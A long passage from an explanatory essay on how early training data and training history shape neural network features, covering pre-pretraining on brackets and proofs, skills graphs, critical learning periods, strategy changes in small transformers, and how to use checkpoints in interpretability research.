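Changing the early training data is usually easier than preventing a feature from forming. If learning A helps a network learn B, training it on A first should let it learn B sooner or from fewer examples.

The early training has a cost of its own, however. Suppose a network normally needs $N_0$ tokens of ordinary text to learn B, but only $N_A$ after a first stage of $n_A$ tokens that teach A:

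$$\text{A helps if } N_A < N_0, \qquad \text{A repays its cost if } n_A + N_A < N_0.$$

Only the first condition is relevant to dependence. Most of these experiments are designed to meet the second, which matters to people who want to save compute.

### Brackets before English

In "Either Socrates is mortal or not", the first word calls for a later one, much as an opening bracket calls for a closing one. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 on a formal language, meaning strings that follow a rule but have no content, and then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call such a first stage *pre-pretraining*. They compared four formal languages:

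| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | One kind of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | Several kinds of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | Every bracket closes, but pairs may cross |
| ww | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

A 160-million-weight model then trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Its loss was lowest when the first stage was 500 steps of Shuffle Dyck, or about 30 million tokens, and a longer first stage helped less. Training on random strings first left the model worse off than having no first stage, so the benefit doesn't come from just any extra training. An equal amount of additional web text also helped less than Shuffle Dyck did.

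Hu and colleagues then generated strings that matched Shuffle Dyck in how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred, but didn't follow its rule. These imitations all helped less than Shuffle Dyck itself, and the closest one helped more than the others. So part of the benefit comes from learning that brackets must close, not just which bracket tends to follow which.

The copying language, ww, didn't lower the loss at any length of training. This is surprising because copying is among the first things language models learn. But the result is weak evidence about induction heads, because a network might learn to repeat the first half of a string without them.

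The savings also appeared in a model with a billion weights. It normally reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens, but when it trained on Shuffle Dyck first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion in total, a third fewer. The researchers calculated that each formal token replaced about 17 tokens of text. However, these runs were far shorter than those of the OLMo models, which trained on more than a trillion tokens.

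### Do the same heads do both jobs?

To find out what carried over, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the network's attention heads that mattered most for Shuffle Dyck before the model had seen any English. After training the whole network on English, they switched off the other half. The model had a lower loss and judged grammar better with the Shuffle Dyck heads than with random sets of heads of the same size. It did poorly when only the other half was active.

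This is good evidence that the finished model uses heads shaped by the first stage, but weaker evidence that those heads still do what they did for brackets. They might have large weights, or sit in layers where every head matters more. The same pruning on a network first trained on random strings would be a useful control. If its surviving heads also beat random sets of heads, the result would depend little on the bracket training.

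The benefit isn't confined to those heads either. Switching off the other half hurt judgements about word forms more than those about sentence structure, although pre-pretraining had improved both. On some individual grammar tests, the model did better without it.

### Proofs before English

*Logic Before Language* (August 2026) extends the method to about 100 billion tokens of text, with models of 254 million weights. Its main first stage consists of formal proofs. The model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and predicts the next step. For example, the premises might be $G \to Q$, $F \to P$ and $G \lor F$, and the goal $Q \lor P$.

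A program generates each proof by starting from the goal and working backwards through up to ten rules from a library of 247. It also makes five versions of each proof with different letters, so memorising particular symbols helps little. After about 2.6 billion tokens, the researchers discard the input and output layers that are tied to the logical symbols, keep everything in between, and train on English.

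Two other models started with about as many tokens of brackets or of simple procedures such as sorting, and one had no first stage. The researchers tested all four on 17 of the elemental tasks from Liu and colleagues' suite:

| First stage | Mean accuracy on the 17 tasks | Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | Rank correlation with the no-first-stage model's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.183 | |
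| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.074 | 0.80 (14 tasks) |
| Sets, sorting and unions | 76.8% | 11.088 | 0.77 (10 tasks) |
| Proofs | 87.4% | 11.074 | 0.80 (14 tasks) |

After 100 billion tokens, the proofs had lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by only 1 per cent, or about 0.01 in the loss. There are several reasons to be careful with the difference on the tasks, which looks far bigger.

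One of the 17 tests has only one question, and because each test counts equally, that answer accounts for 5.9 points of the mean. This is more than half of the gap between the model trained first on proofs and the one with no first stage. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one of the pre-pretrained models reached 80 per cent, so a task that only the ordinary model learned would have been excluded. The results on plurals and "-ing" forms are more reliable because those two tests have 344 questions in total, and the proof model also scored highest on them. However, each condition had only one full training run.

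It is unclear how much sooner the skills emerged. According to the abstract, the proof model reached 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model, but the ordinary model finished at 77.3 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the ordinary model passed 80 per cent earlier in training and then got worse.

The order of the skills seems to have changed little, since the correlation of 0.80 is close to the average of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found between ordinary models. If the model had learned one particular prerequisite from proofs, we would expect the skills that need it to move ahead of the others, whereas a general head start would not change the order. But the data are compatible with either explanation, because with 14 tasks the 95 per cent interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and the correlation between the proof model and the bracket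 model was only 0.56.

It is also unclear whether logic made the difference. The proof model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, while the others trained on sequences of up to 128, with half the learning rate. The English text came in sequences of 2,048, so the proof model may have benefited from practice with long inputs. The bracket model saw more than 80 times as many bracket tokens as Hu and colleagues had found best for a model of similar size. A fairer control would be a model trained on the same proofs with their steps scrambled.

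### Maps of which skills help which

Earlier work tried to measure such effects for many skills together. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Mayee Chen (not the Chen of the BERT study), Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a *skills graph*. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if learning B from an even mixture of A and B examples takes no more examples in total than learning B from its own examples alone. Training on A therefore reduces the number of B examples needed.

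This rule is demanding because half of the mixture is about A, so an arrow means that A cuts the number of B examples needed by at least half. A skill that cut the number by only 30 per cent would get no arrow. A real prerequisite could also get no arrow if the examples of B already give enough practice in A.

The rule also doesn't account for order, since the network trains on A and B together. In one experiment, a model learned to give the last digit of a sum in 32 per cent fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit. The last digit doesn't depend on the tens digit, because carrying goes from the last digit to the tens. The two tasks probably share a step, such as finding which digits line up. An arrow therefore shows that A's data help the network learn B, which is a looser relation than developmental dependence.

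The number of arrows depends heavily on how the researchers divide the data into skills. When they grouped a set of instructions by type, 97 per cent of the possible arrows were present. When they grouped legal texts by source, only 4 per cent were. The figure for Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, was 43 per cent.

The Skill-It algorithm uses the graph to decide what to train on next. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from skill $i$ to skill $j$, and $L_j$ is the current loss on skill $j$, the share $p_i$ of skill $i$ in the data changes according to

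$$p_i^{\text{new}} \propto p_i^{\text{old}} \exp\Big(\eta \sum_j A_{ij} L_j\Big).$$

A skill gets more weight when it helps others that the network still does badly. As those improve, its advantage shrinks.

In one artificial reasoning task, each example is a shuffled chain of statements such as "r is 1, y is not r, b is not y", and the model has to give the value of one letter. Skill-It reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on this task, over 35 points higher than random sampling. On Natural Instructions, its loss was only 3.2 per cent lower than with random sampling.

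Choosing the right data seems to account for most of the gain on single tasks. Mixing in a related task in fixed proportions lowered the loss by 11 per cent for judging whether a text supports or opposes a claim, and Skill-It, which changes the proportions during training, lowered it by 13.6 per cent. For writing questions in Spanish, the reductions were 4.1 and 5.3 per cent.

The largest experiment used a fixed mix of training data, so it didn't test the effect of order. Mayee Chen and colleagues took a model with 3 billion weights, already trained on a trillion tokens, and found that one billion more tokens in Skill-It's proportions improved it more than three billion drawn evenly from seven sources. About 42 per cent of the Skill-It text came from one web collection, which would have supplied 14 per cent under even sampling, so the benefit may be due to better text.

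Hu and colleagues mention two successors from 2025, *Aioli* and *Adaptive Data Optimization*, as attempts to find curricula for language models automatically. Mayee Chen and Hu both worked on *Aioli*. Work on the first stage of training has also increased quickly. *Logic Before Language* cites four other studies from 2026 alone that train language models on symbolic data before text.

### Blurred images first

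All of these experiments try to help the network, but giving it a bad start and seeing whether it recovers is just as informative. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modelled such experiments on childhood cataracts, which can permanently impair sight even after surgery.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For the first epochs, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained the network on clear images for another 160 epochs, as many as a network trained only on clear images received in total. The network recovered if the blur ended early, but if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times the normal rate.

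The researchers also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and did little or none late in training.

Achille and colleagues still found a critical period, though a longer one, when they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. In the original experiment, the rate fell by 3 per cent every epoch, which could have explained the effect. By epoch 60 it was about a sixth of its starting value, so a network whose blur ended then had to learn fine detail in smaller steps. The critical period also appeared with other architectures and with Adam, and was more severe in deeper networks.

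The network may perform worse because it missed an early prerequisite or because it learned something else instead. Two comparisons help distinguish these explanations. Networks first trained on upside-down images, or on images with scrambled labels, recovered almost completely. Upside-down photographs contain the same edges and textures as normal ones, so those features could form on time.

Showing a network pure noise early in training did less damage than showing it blurred images. A network that sees noise in place of photographs can't learn fine detail or anything else about them, so if the lack of early detail were the whole problem, noise should have done at least as much damage as blur. Blurred images let a network make some progress with coarse shapes and colours, and this partial success seems to interfere with later learning. Much of the damage would then come from competition,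 as when a word-association strategy kept syntactic attention from forming in BERT.

Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to label $y$ for image $x$, and the average is over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. This quantity rose and then fell during training, and was high in the same epochs when blur did the most harm. Normally the middle layers accounted for most of it. After a long period of blur, the top layers accounted for most of it, and training on clear images no longer changed that. The measure shows where the damage is, but doesn't establish its cause.

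### Two pathways racing to explain the same data

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the cause of critical learning periods in networks simple enough to write down the equations. Their network has two pathways, like two eyes, and adds their outputs. Each pathway is a chain of linear layers.

The product model from the induction circuit gives the idea. Let pathway A consist of two weights of size $a$ and pathway B of two weights of size $b$, with a correct output of 1:

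$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a^2 - b^2)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = a\,e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b\,e, \qquad e = 1 - a^2 - b^2.$$

The rates apply to each weight separately. Both pathways learn from the same remaining error $e$, so once A has removed it, B stops learning, however little it has learned.

In this model the ratio of $a$ to $b$ stays constant while both pathways are learning. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.01, but something blocks B for the first two units of time. The loss falls by only about 1 per cent in that period, yet A ends up supplying 98 per cent of the output.

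A small head start matters more in deeper pathways. With three weights in each pathway, $1/b - 1/a$ stays constant instead of the ratio $a/b$. If A's weights start 2 per cent larger than B's, at 0.0102 against 0.01, the final split is about 96 to 4. With two weights per pathway, the same head start gives 51 to 49.

Kleinman and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with four layers per pathway. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. Blocking B later affected only the features that the network hadn't learned yet, and blocking it near the end had no effect. In another simulation, they blocked B early and also permanently removed one feature from A. After the block ended, B learned that feature and no others. So B could still learn, but A had already learned the other features, which left no error in them for B to correct.

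They conclude that critical periods come mainly from the depth of the network and the structure of the data. Some other possible causes, such as a falling learning rate or neurons that get stuck at zero, are certainly absent here. But in the two-pathway simulations, the network as a whole still reaches the right output, so the simulations explain why one pathway stays idle but not why the error tripled in the blur experiment. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise treats the result as a special case, in which one half of a network compensates for a defect in the other.

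Two further results are more similar to the blur case. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), temporarily blurring one of an image classifier's two inputs lowered its final accuracy, and longer blurring lowered it more. In a second linear model, which fills in missing entries of a table, Kleinman and colleagues found that training on one task could harm performance on the next when features from the first task fitted the second task's training data well enough but generalised badly.

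### Why easy-first training often gains little

*Curriculum learning* presents examples from easy to hard. It didn't work well in the Skill-It experiments on chains of reasoning, where each step builds on the one before, even though it should if simple features make complex ones learnable. Models trained on easy-first, hard-first and random order all got stuck on four of the five skills. The curriculum ranked examples by a pretrained model's loss, but an example with low loss isn't necessarily a prerequisite for the others.

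Another reason is that ordinary data already contain easy examples. Early in training, a network learns mostly from these anyway, because hard examples don't yet provide a useful gradient. Suppose a network needs 1 billion tokens of simple text to learn a basic skill, and a fifth of ordinary text is simple. Ordinary training then takes 5 billion tokens to teach the skill, while a curriculum of only simple text takes 1 billion. The 4 billion tokens saved are 40 per cent of a 10-billion-token run, but only 0.4 per cent of a trillion-token run.

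Pre-pretraining may also give a fixed head start. Hu and colleagues saved about half a billion tokens, which was a third of their run but would be half a per cent of the 100 billion tokens in *Logic Before Language*. A head start of that size would fit the 1 per cent difference in perplexity there, but not the gap of 10 points on the elemental tasks. If that gap holds up in repeated runs with larger tests, the benefit doesn't simply become negligible in longer runs.

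Training a network on simple data first can also do harm. The blurred images are the clearest example, and too much training on brackets made Hu and colleagues' models worse. The simple data have to help the network learn the features it will need later, and training on them has to end before the network comes to rely on a strategy that works only for those data.

Early or additional simple data should help most when the final data contain few simple cases. The 16-bit parity is an extreme example, since no network learned it without the smaller parities. Writing questions in Spanish is a milder example, making up 0.2 per cent of Natural Instructions. Spanish as a whole makes up 5 per cent and question writing 4 per cent, so a model can get much more practice at each skill separately than at both together.

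### From useful data to a useful feature

Nearly all of these experiments can show only facilitating dependence, because the network also learned B without the head start. To show strict dependence, researchers would have to keep A out of training, but they can't remove short phrases from English text and still keep its long-distance grammar.

Finding the feature responsible is harder still, because a network learns many things at once from a dataset. Training on brackets gives it practice in matching pairs, counting and carrying information over long distances, and any of these could help with "either" and "or". Comparing datasets that differ in one respect, as Hu and colleagues did with their imitations, narrows the possibilities, but it identifies a property of the data rather than a part of the network.

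To test whether the bracket heads make English easier to learn, researchers could train a network on brackets and then make three copies. They would reset the bracket heads to random weights in the first copy, reset the same number of other heads from the same layers in the second, and leave the third unchanged. All three would then train on English. If only the first copy lost the advantage gained from bracket training, that advantage would come from the bracket heads. If both reset copies kept it, it would come from elsewhere, perhaps from the layers between the attention heads or just from a better overall scale of the weights.

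## What training history adds to the reading of a finished model

People who study the inside of a network usually have only its finished weights. Saphra's essay gives examples of how this can mislead them, and the reasoning behind those examples is short:

1. Some parts of a trained network are there because they met a need earlier in training that has since passed or changed.
2. The finished network may not show which parts these are.
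3. So anyone who infers a part's purpose from the finished network alone can get it wrong.

The conclusion is only that such errors can happen. A few good examples are enough to support it, but they wouldn't show how common the errors are.

### Parts that outlast their first use

The class-selective neurons of image classifiers are the clearest example of a part that was useful early in training but no longer is. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that these neurons form because the network is still close to linear early on, so a neuron in an early layer that responds to cats could contribute almost directly to the output. This shortcut would stop being useful as the layers specialise. To test the idea, they measured the similarity between representations in the first and last layers, and found that it was much higher early in training than later. This fits their explanation but is only indirect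 evidence that the network uses such a shortcut, and they still call the idea speculation.

Components can also change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact summary of the task a prompt demonstrates, such as naming capitals. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

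In seven of the 12 finished models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both roles. Yet in most models, the function-vector heads still copied more strongly than about 90 per cent of all heads. Someone who saw only the finished model might assume that this mild copying is part of the heads' function. The heads' training history suggests that the copying could be left over from an earlier stage, although one computation might serve both purposes.

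Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Şahin and colleagues' model with weakened copying is evidence against a strong version of this, since it learned "Cairo"-type tasks about as early and almost as well as the ordinary model. A head can apparently have one role early in training and another later without needing the first to learn the second.

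### What ablation can miss

Ablating a finished network can't reveal a transient prerequisite, because the network no longer needs it. Ablating earlier checkpoints may not reveal it either. Even in the first epochs, Ranadive and colleagues did less damage by switching off the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers than by switching off random ones, though the difference was smaller than it was later in training. They had to penalize selectivity during training to find that the network needed selective neurons to learn well.

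Vestiges cause the opposite problem, because removing a useless part can do harm. Suppose a useful feature has the direction $u$ and a vestigial one the direction $v$, both of length 1, with $u \cdot v = c$. Removing everything along $v$ turns $u$ into $u - cv$, and the useful signal that remains is

$$u \cdot (u - cv) = 1 - c^2.$$

If $c = 0.5$, the network loses a quarter of the useful signal. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (*Hidden, Not Deleted*, 2026) studied a small network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, and likewise found that removing one feature's direction can damage another feature.

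Later layers may also have adjusted to a vestige's usual output, in which case setting that output to zero gives them inputs they have never received. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by replacing each head's output with its average. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region stops a bird from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. An ordinary ablation is always sudden, because the rest of the network has no chance to adapt before the test.

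Better tests on the finished network can correct some of these errors without any checkpoints from training. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, the models did worse at learning tasks from examples. They then repeated the test but kept any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads. The first result had come from heads that belonged to both groups.

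### A network that changed its strategy

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a small transformer that shows how a snapshot can mislead and how easily someone can invent a history for it. The paper follows up on the study that clamped the parts of an induction circuit, and uses much the same two-layer network and task. The network sees images of two handwritten characters with their labels, then has to label a new image of one of them.

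This time each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training. If the sequence is "X, 24, Y, 25, X", the network can get the answer, 24, in two ways. It can copy the label that follows the earlier X, or it can use the pairing of X with 24 that it learned in training. To find out which it does, the researchers swapped the labels to give "X, 25, Y, 24, X". A network that copies from the context now answers 25, and one that uses the learned pairing still answers 24.

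The network used the context first and gradually switched to memory, with both strategies present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The memory strategy still needed the right label to appear somewhere in the sequence, but it no longer mattered which character the label was beside. Singh and colleagues therefore call it *context-constrained in-weights learning*. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar fading of in-context learning in a different artificial task, classifying random vectors.

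A network with one layer can learn the memory strategy just as well. But when the researchers removed the first layer's contributions from the finished two-layer network, they found that it relied on both layers. They tested it on sequences where the correct label stood beside an unrelated character:

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The first layer's direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
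| First-layer input to the second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| First-layer input to the second layer's values | 59.3% |
| First-layer input to the second layer's keys | 57.5% |

Someone with only this table might conclude that the task requires two layers. The second layer also contains what look like ordinary induction heads, which might suggest that the network still learns from context.

The two strategies share the second layer. The context strategy is an induction circuit. First-layer heads attend from each label to the character before it, and the second layer compares the new image with those characters and copies the matching label. When the memory strategy takes over, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead. Singh and colleagues believe these heads then supply something like a typical image of the character that goes with that label, so the second layer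 could keep comparing and copying as before. They couldn't confirm this directly, but it would explain why the keys and values at the labels still depend on the first layer.

They tested the sharing by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, each network behaved much as it had with its own, except during the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint and let the second layer keep changing, the network's behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The change of strategy therefore happened in the first layer.

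The study doesn't establish that the network uses two layers for its memory strategy because it once needed them for the context strategy. In another run, the researchers kept first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, so the context strategy never appeared. The memory strategy still developed much as usual, so the context strategy isn't a prerequisite for it. The researchers don't report whether the finished network in that run also relied on both layers. If it did, the context strategy couldn't have caused that reliance.

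Another result makes a legacy less likely. When the researchers trained a network only on sequences that the memory strategy could solve and the context strategy couldn't, its second layer still spent part of training in a form that the context strategy could use. Two-layer networks may tend to learn the memory strategy in a way that involves both layers. Inventing a history for part of a finished network is as easy as inventing a purpose for it, which Saphra warned against.

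### How the early strategy depended on the later one

The memory strategy helps the network learn the context strategy, even though the context strategy appears first. When Singh and colleagues assigned the labels at random in every sequence, which made memory useless, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned the context strategy much sooner when memory could also solve the task.

To find out why, the researchers took the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run, froze them in a new network, and trained the rest on sequences with random labels. The new network learned the context strategy quickly. But the ordinary run had also used the context strategy for a time, which might have shaped its second layer, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from the network that had only been able to use memory. Layers taken from about 10 to 32 million sequences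 into training worked, but earlier and later ones did not. The later ones had probably become too specialised.

The context strategy therefore depends on parts that the slower memory strategy helps to build long before the network does well on memory tests. This dependence is facilitating, in the terms used for other features. A fully formed memory strategy has the opposite effect. When the researchers took checkpoints from the network trained only for memory and switched them to ordinary sequences, the context strategy appeared briefly and then faded in early checkpoints, but never appeared in late ones.

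Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and describe it with a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2.$$

The strength of the context strategy is $abc$, and the strength of the memory strategy is $dbc$. Both contain $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two things the first layer can do. The constant $\mu$ is a small disadvantage that the context strategy has even when it works perfectly, and $\alpha$ penalises the first layer for doing both at once.

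While all four numbers are small, gradient descent changes $b$ at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} \approx 2c\,\big[a + (1+\mu)\,d\big].$$

If only the context strategy can solve the task, the term with $d$ disappears. With $a = d$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the shared part therefore grows 2.1 times as fast when both strategies are available. Once the context strategy works, with $a = b = c = 1$, $d$ changes at the rate

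$$\frac{dd}{dt} = 2\mu(1-d) - 2\alpha d.$$

If $\mu$ is zero, $d$ shrinks and the context strategy stays. If $\mu$ is positive, $d$ grows from a small start, and as the memory strategy removes the remaining error, the penalty drives $a$ towards zero. In the full model, the vector for $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, so the memory strategy takes longer to learn.

The mathematical model suggested a way to make the context strategy last. This strategy normally has to match two different drawings of the same character, which probably puts it at a disadvantage. When the researchers used the same drawing both times, the strategy persisted, and in a 12-layer network it showed no sign of declining. The mathematical model also predicted a brief setback for the memory strategy while the context strategy was forming. The researchers then found a similar setback in the real network, though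 they don't fully understand it. These successful predictions make the mathematical model more credible than a curve fitted afterwards would be.

### The objection that the weights settle everything

A network calculates its output from its input and its weights. If someone copied the weights of a trained network into an untrained network with the same architecture, the second network would behave exactly like the first. Training history therefore adds nothing to a complete account of what the network computes.

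This is correct, and it also applies to what the network will learn next. The next step of gradient descent depends on the current weights, the next batch of data and any running averages the optimiser has stored. Two networks that match in all of these will go on to learn the same things, however different their training histories.

Nobody can read an explanation of a model's behaviour directly from its billions of weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one could in principle write a language model as a single formula, but that the formula wouldn't explain what the model does in any particular situation. Researchers have to decide which parts of the model matter and what those parts might be doing, and training history helps with both.

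Training history can rule out some explanations of a finished model. If a structure is already present in the untrained network, for example, the network didn't learn it to solve the task. According to Biderman and colleagues, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input influence the output) both give plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Comparing a finished model with its untrained starting point is a simple check on results from these methods.

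A model's training history can also suggest what further training will do. In the experiments with fixed second layers, a new network learned the context strategy quickly when it was given the layer from the end of an ordinary run. It didn't when given layers from late in the run that allowed only memory, even though both runs had ended with the memory strategy. The difference must lie in the weights, but someone who tested only how well the networks remembered labels could easily miss it. The network in the ordinary run also trained to the end on sequences that both strategies could solve, so its recent data may matter more than its earlier use of the context strategy.

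A network may seem to have lost a feature it still has. Samanta and colleagues found that restoring a single bias, a constant added to an output, could partly bring back detection of a feature that the output no longer responded to. The bias had kept the signal below the level at which the output responds. They conclude that a lack of response isn't enough to show that the network has forgotten the feature. Someone who knew from earlier checkpoints that the network once detected the feature would have a reason to check whether it was still there.

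### Two meanings of "function"

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the question "What is this part for?", which philosophers of biology have long distinguished. Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the system that contains it. Larry Wright defines it as the effect that explains why the part is there. Ruth Millikan's related account defines a trait's function as, roughly, what its ancestors did that caused the trait to be copied.

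A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Wright's account says the heart's function is to pump, because pumping, not the noise, is why animals have hearts. Cummins's account says the function depends on which ability we want to explain. Pumping explains how blood circulates, while the noise helps explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope.

Wright's account carries over to neural networks more easily than Millikan's, because training a single network doesn't copy its parts from parents to offspring. A part can still be there because some effect of it lowered the loss. The two accounts give different answers for the examples above:

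| Part | What it contributes now (Cummins) | Why it is there (Wright) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers | Little to overall accuracy | They helped the network learn at the start |
| First-layer heads in the network that changed its strategy | They help it recall the right label | Training first favoured them for linking labels to the characters before them, and later for their present role |
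| A by-product that never affected the loss | Nothing | It has no function, only a cause |

The second row shows that Wright's question may not have a single answer. The heads' function is to help with memory if only recent training counts, but they have had two functions if the whole run counts.

The objection holds for functions in Cummins's sense, which depend only on the finished network. Claims about functions in Wright's sense are about training, so the finished weights can be evidence for them but can't make them true. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) similarly divides the research into mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model computes its output, and developmental interpretability, which studies how its algorithms emerge and change.

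People make errors when they assume that a component formed for the function it has now, or that it still has the role it had early in training. For example, an ablation may show that a head helps to predict "or", but it doesn't show that the head formed for this purpose.

### A procedure for reading a model

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that seems to carry information about "either" forward to the place where the model must predict "or". The claim that this head helps to predict "or" is about the finished model, so the researcher can test it without any checkpoints. They can replace the head's output with its average and see how far the probability of "or" falls, then do the same with random heads from the same layer. They can also use inputs, such as the swapped labels, for which rival explanations predict different answers.

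For a claim about how the model learned the construction, the researcher needs its history. About a dozen checkpoints are enough for a first look:

- the untrained network;
- several early checkpoints, each at roughly twice the step number of the one before;
- a few just before and after the model begins to predict "or" correctly;
- the final model.

Evenly spaced checkpoints would be a poor choice. With ten checkpoints in a 143,000-step run, the first would come at step 14,300, long after Pythia-sized models have probably formed their induction heads.

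At each checkpoint, the researcher should measure how well the model predicts "or", how strongly the head attends to "either", and how much removing the head changes the prediction. A continuous score, such as the probability of "or", is better than a pass/fail score. The researcher should also measure the loss on either/or sentences separately from the loss on all text, because Biderman and colleagues cite work in which smooth overall curves hid sudden gains in particular skills.

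Testing all the heads at every checkpoint is important because tracing back only those that perform a role in the final model would miss heads that performed it earlier and then stopped, as some strong induction heads did in the models Xu examined. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) follows the roles of components through successive snapshots of OLMo-7B and compares each snapshot with the final model.

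| What the checkpoints show | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is already in the untrained network | It comes from the architecture or the input | See whether training makes it stronger or more useful |
| Ablation does harm early but not at the end | It is a vestige, and perhaps a transient prerequisite | Suppress it early in one new run and late in another |
| It forms before the ability, and ablation still does harm at the end | The model uses it, but may not have needed it to learn | Suppress it from the start of a new run |
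| The same component is active throughout, but the model's behaviour changes | Its role, or that of a part connected to it, has changed | Swap layers between checkpoints |

Swapping layers needs no further training, so it is a good test to try before one that takes more compute. A successful swap is more informative than a failed one, because a swap can fail even when the two layers do the same job, if they represent the information along different directions.

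Showing that a model needed a part in order to learn, or changing how the next model trains, requires intervening during training. Ablating checkpoints isn't enough, even at the right time. When Singh and colleagues' network relied most on context, removing three first-layer heads reduced its accuracy on the test of that strategy to chance. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout. The context strategy appeared only slightly later than usual, so the network hardly needed the heads to learn the strategy, even though it had needed them to use it.

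Researchers can intervene in a smaller model of the same family. They need several random seeds and a control that suppresses something comparable. Starting the suppression at different times shows when the part matters. They should also measure the untargeted heads, which may compensate. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the induction scores of the heads in Pythia-14M mostly moved in the same direction, but in Pythia-160M some heads became much weaker while others became stronger.

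As of 2026, open language model families with pretraining checkpoints include Pythia from EleutherAI, the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (among them OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and OLMoE) and the LLM360 models. Pythia is especially useful for studying early training because its checkpoints start with the untrained network and are closely spaced at first. The Gradient also recommends MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models with different random seeds, and Mistral, a Stanford project that trained GPT-2 models and is unrelated to the company of the same name.

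Outsiders have neither checkpoints nor weights for most commercial models, so they can test only behaviour. If only the final weights are available, researchers can still study what a model's features do now, but any claim about how those features developed is a conjecture. Finding the same structure in an open model and following its development there can make the conjecture more plausible. The two models may still have learned it in different ways, especially if their training data differ.

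Comparing finished models that differ only in their random seeds can also help. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure and a behaviour vary together across many such models, they are probably linked. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence against a link, because all the models may have enough of the structure, as may have been the case with syntactic attention in BERT.

A researcher with access to the weights can also continue training the model. After removing the suspected head, they could train the model briefly on ordinary text and see whether it recovers. A quick recovery would mean that the model can work without the head, but not that the head did nothing before its removal. To look for traces of a lost ability, they could train the model on examples that require it and compare its progress with that of a similar model that never had the ability. Faster learning would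 suggest that useful parts remain, although they may have survived because they serve some other purpose.
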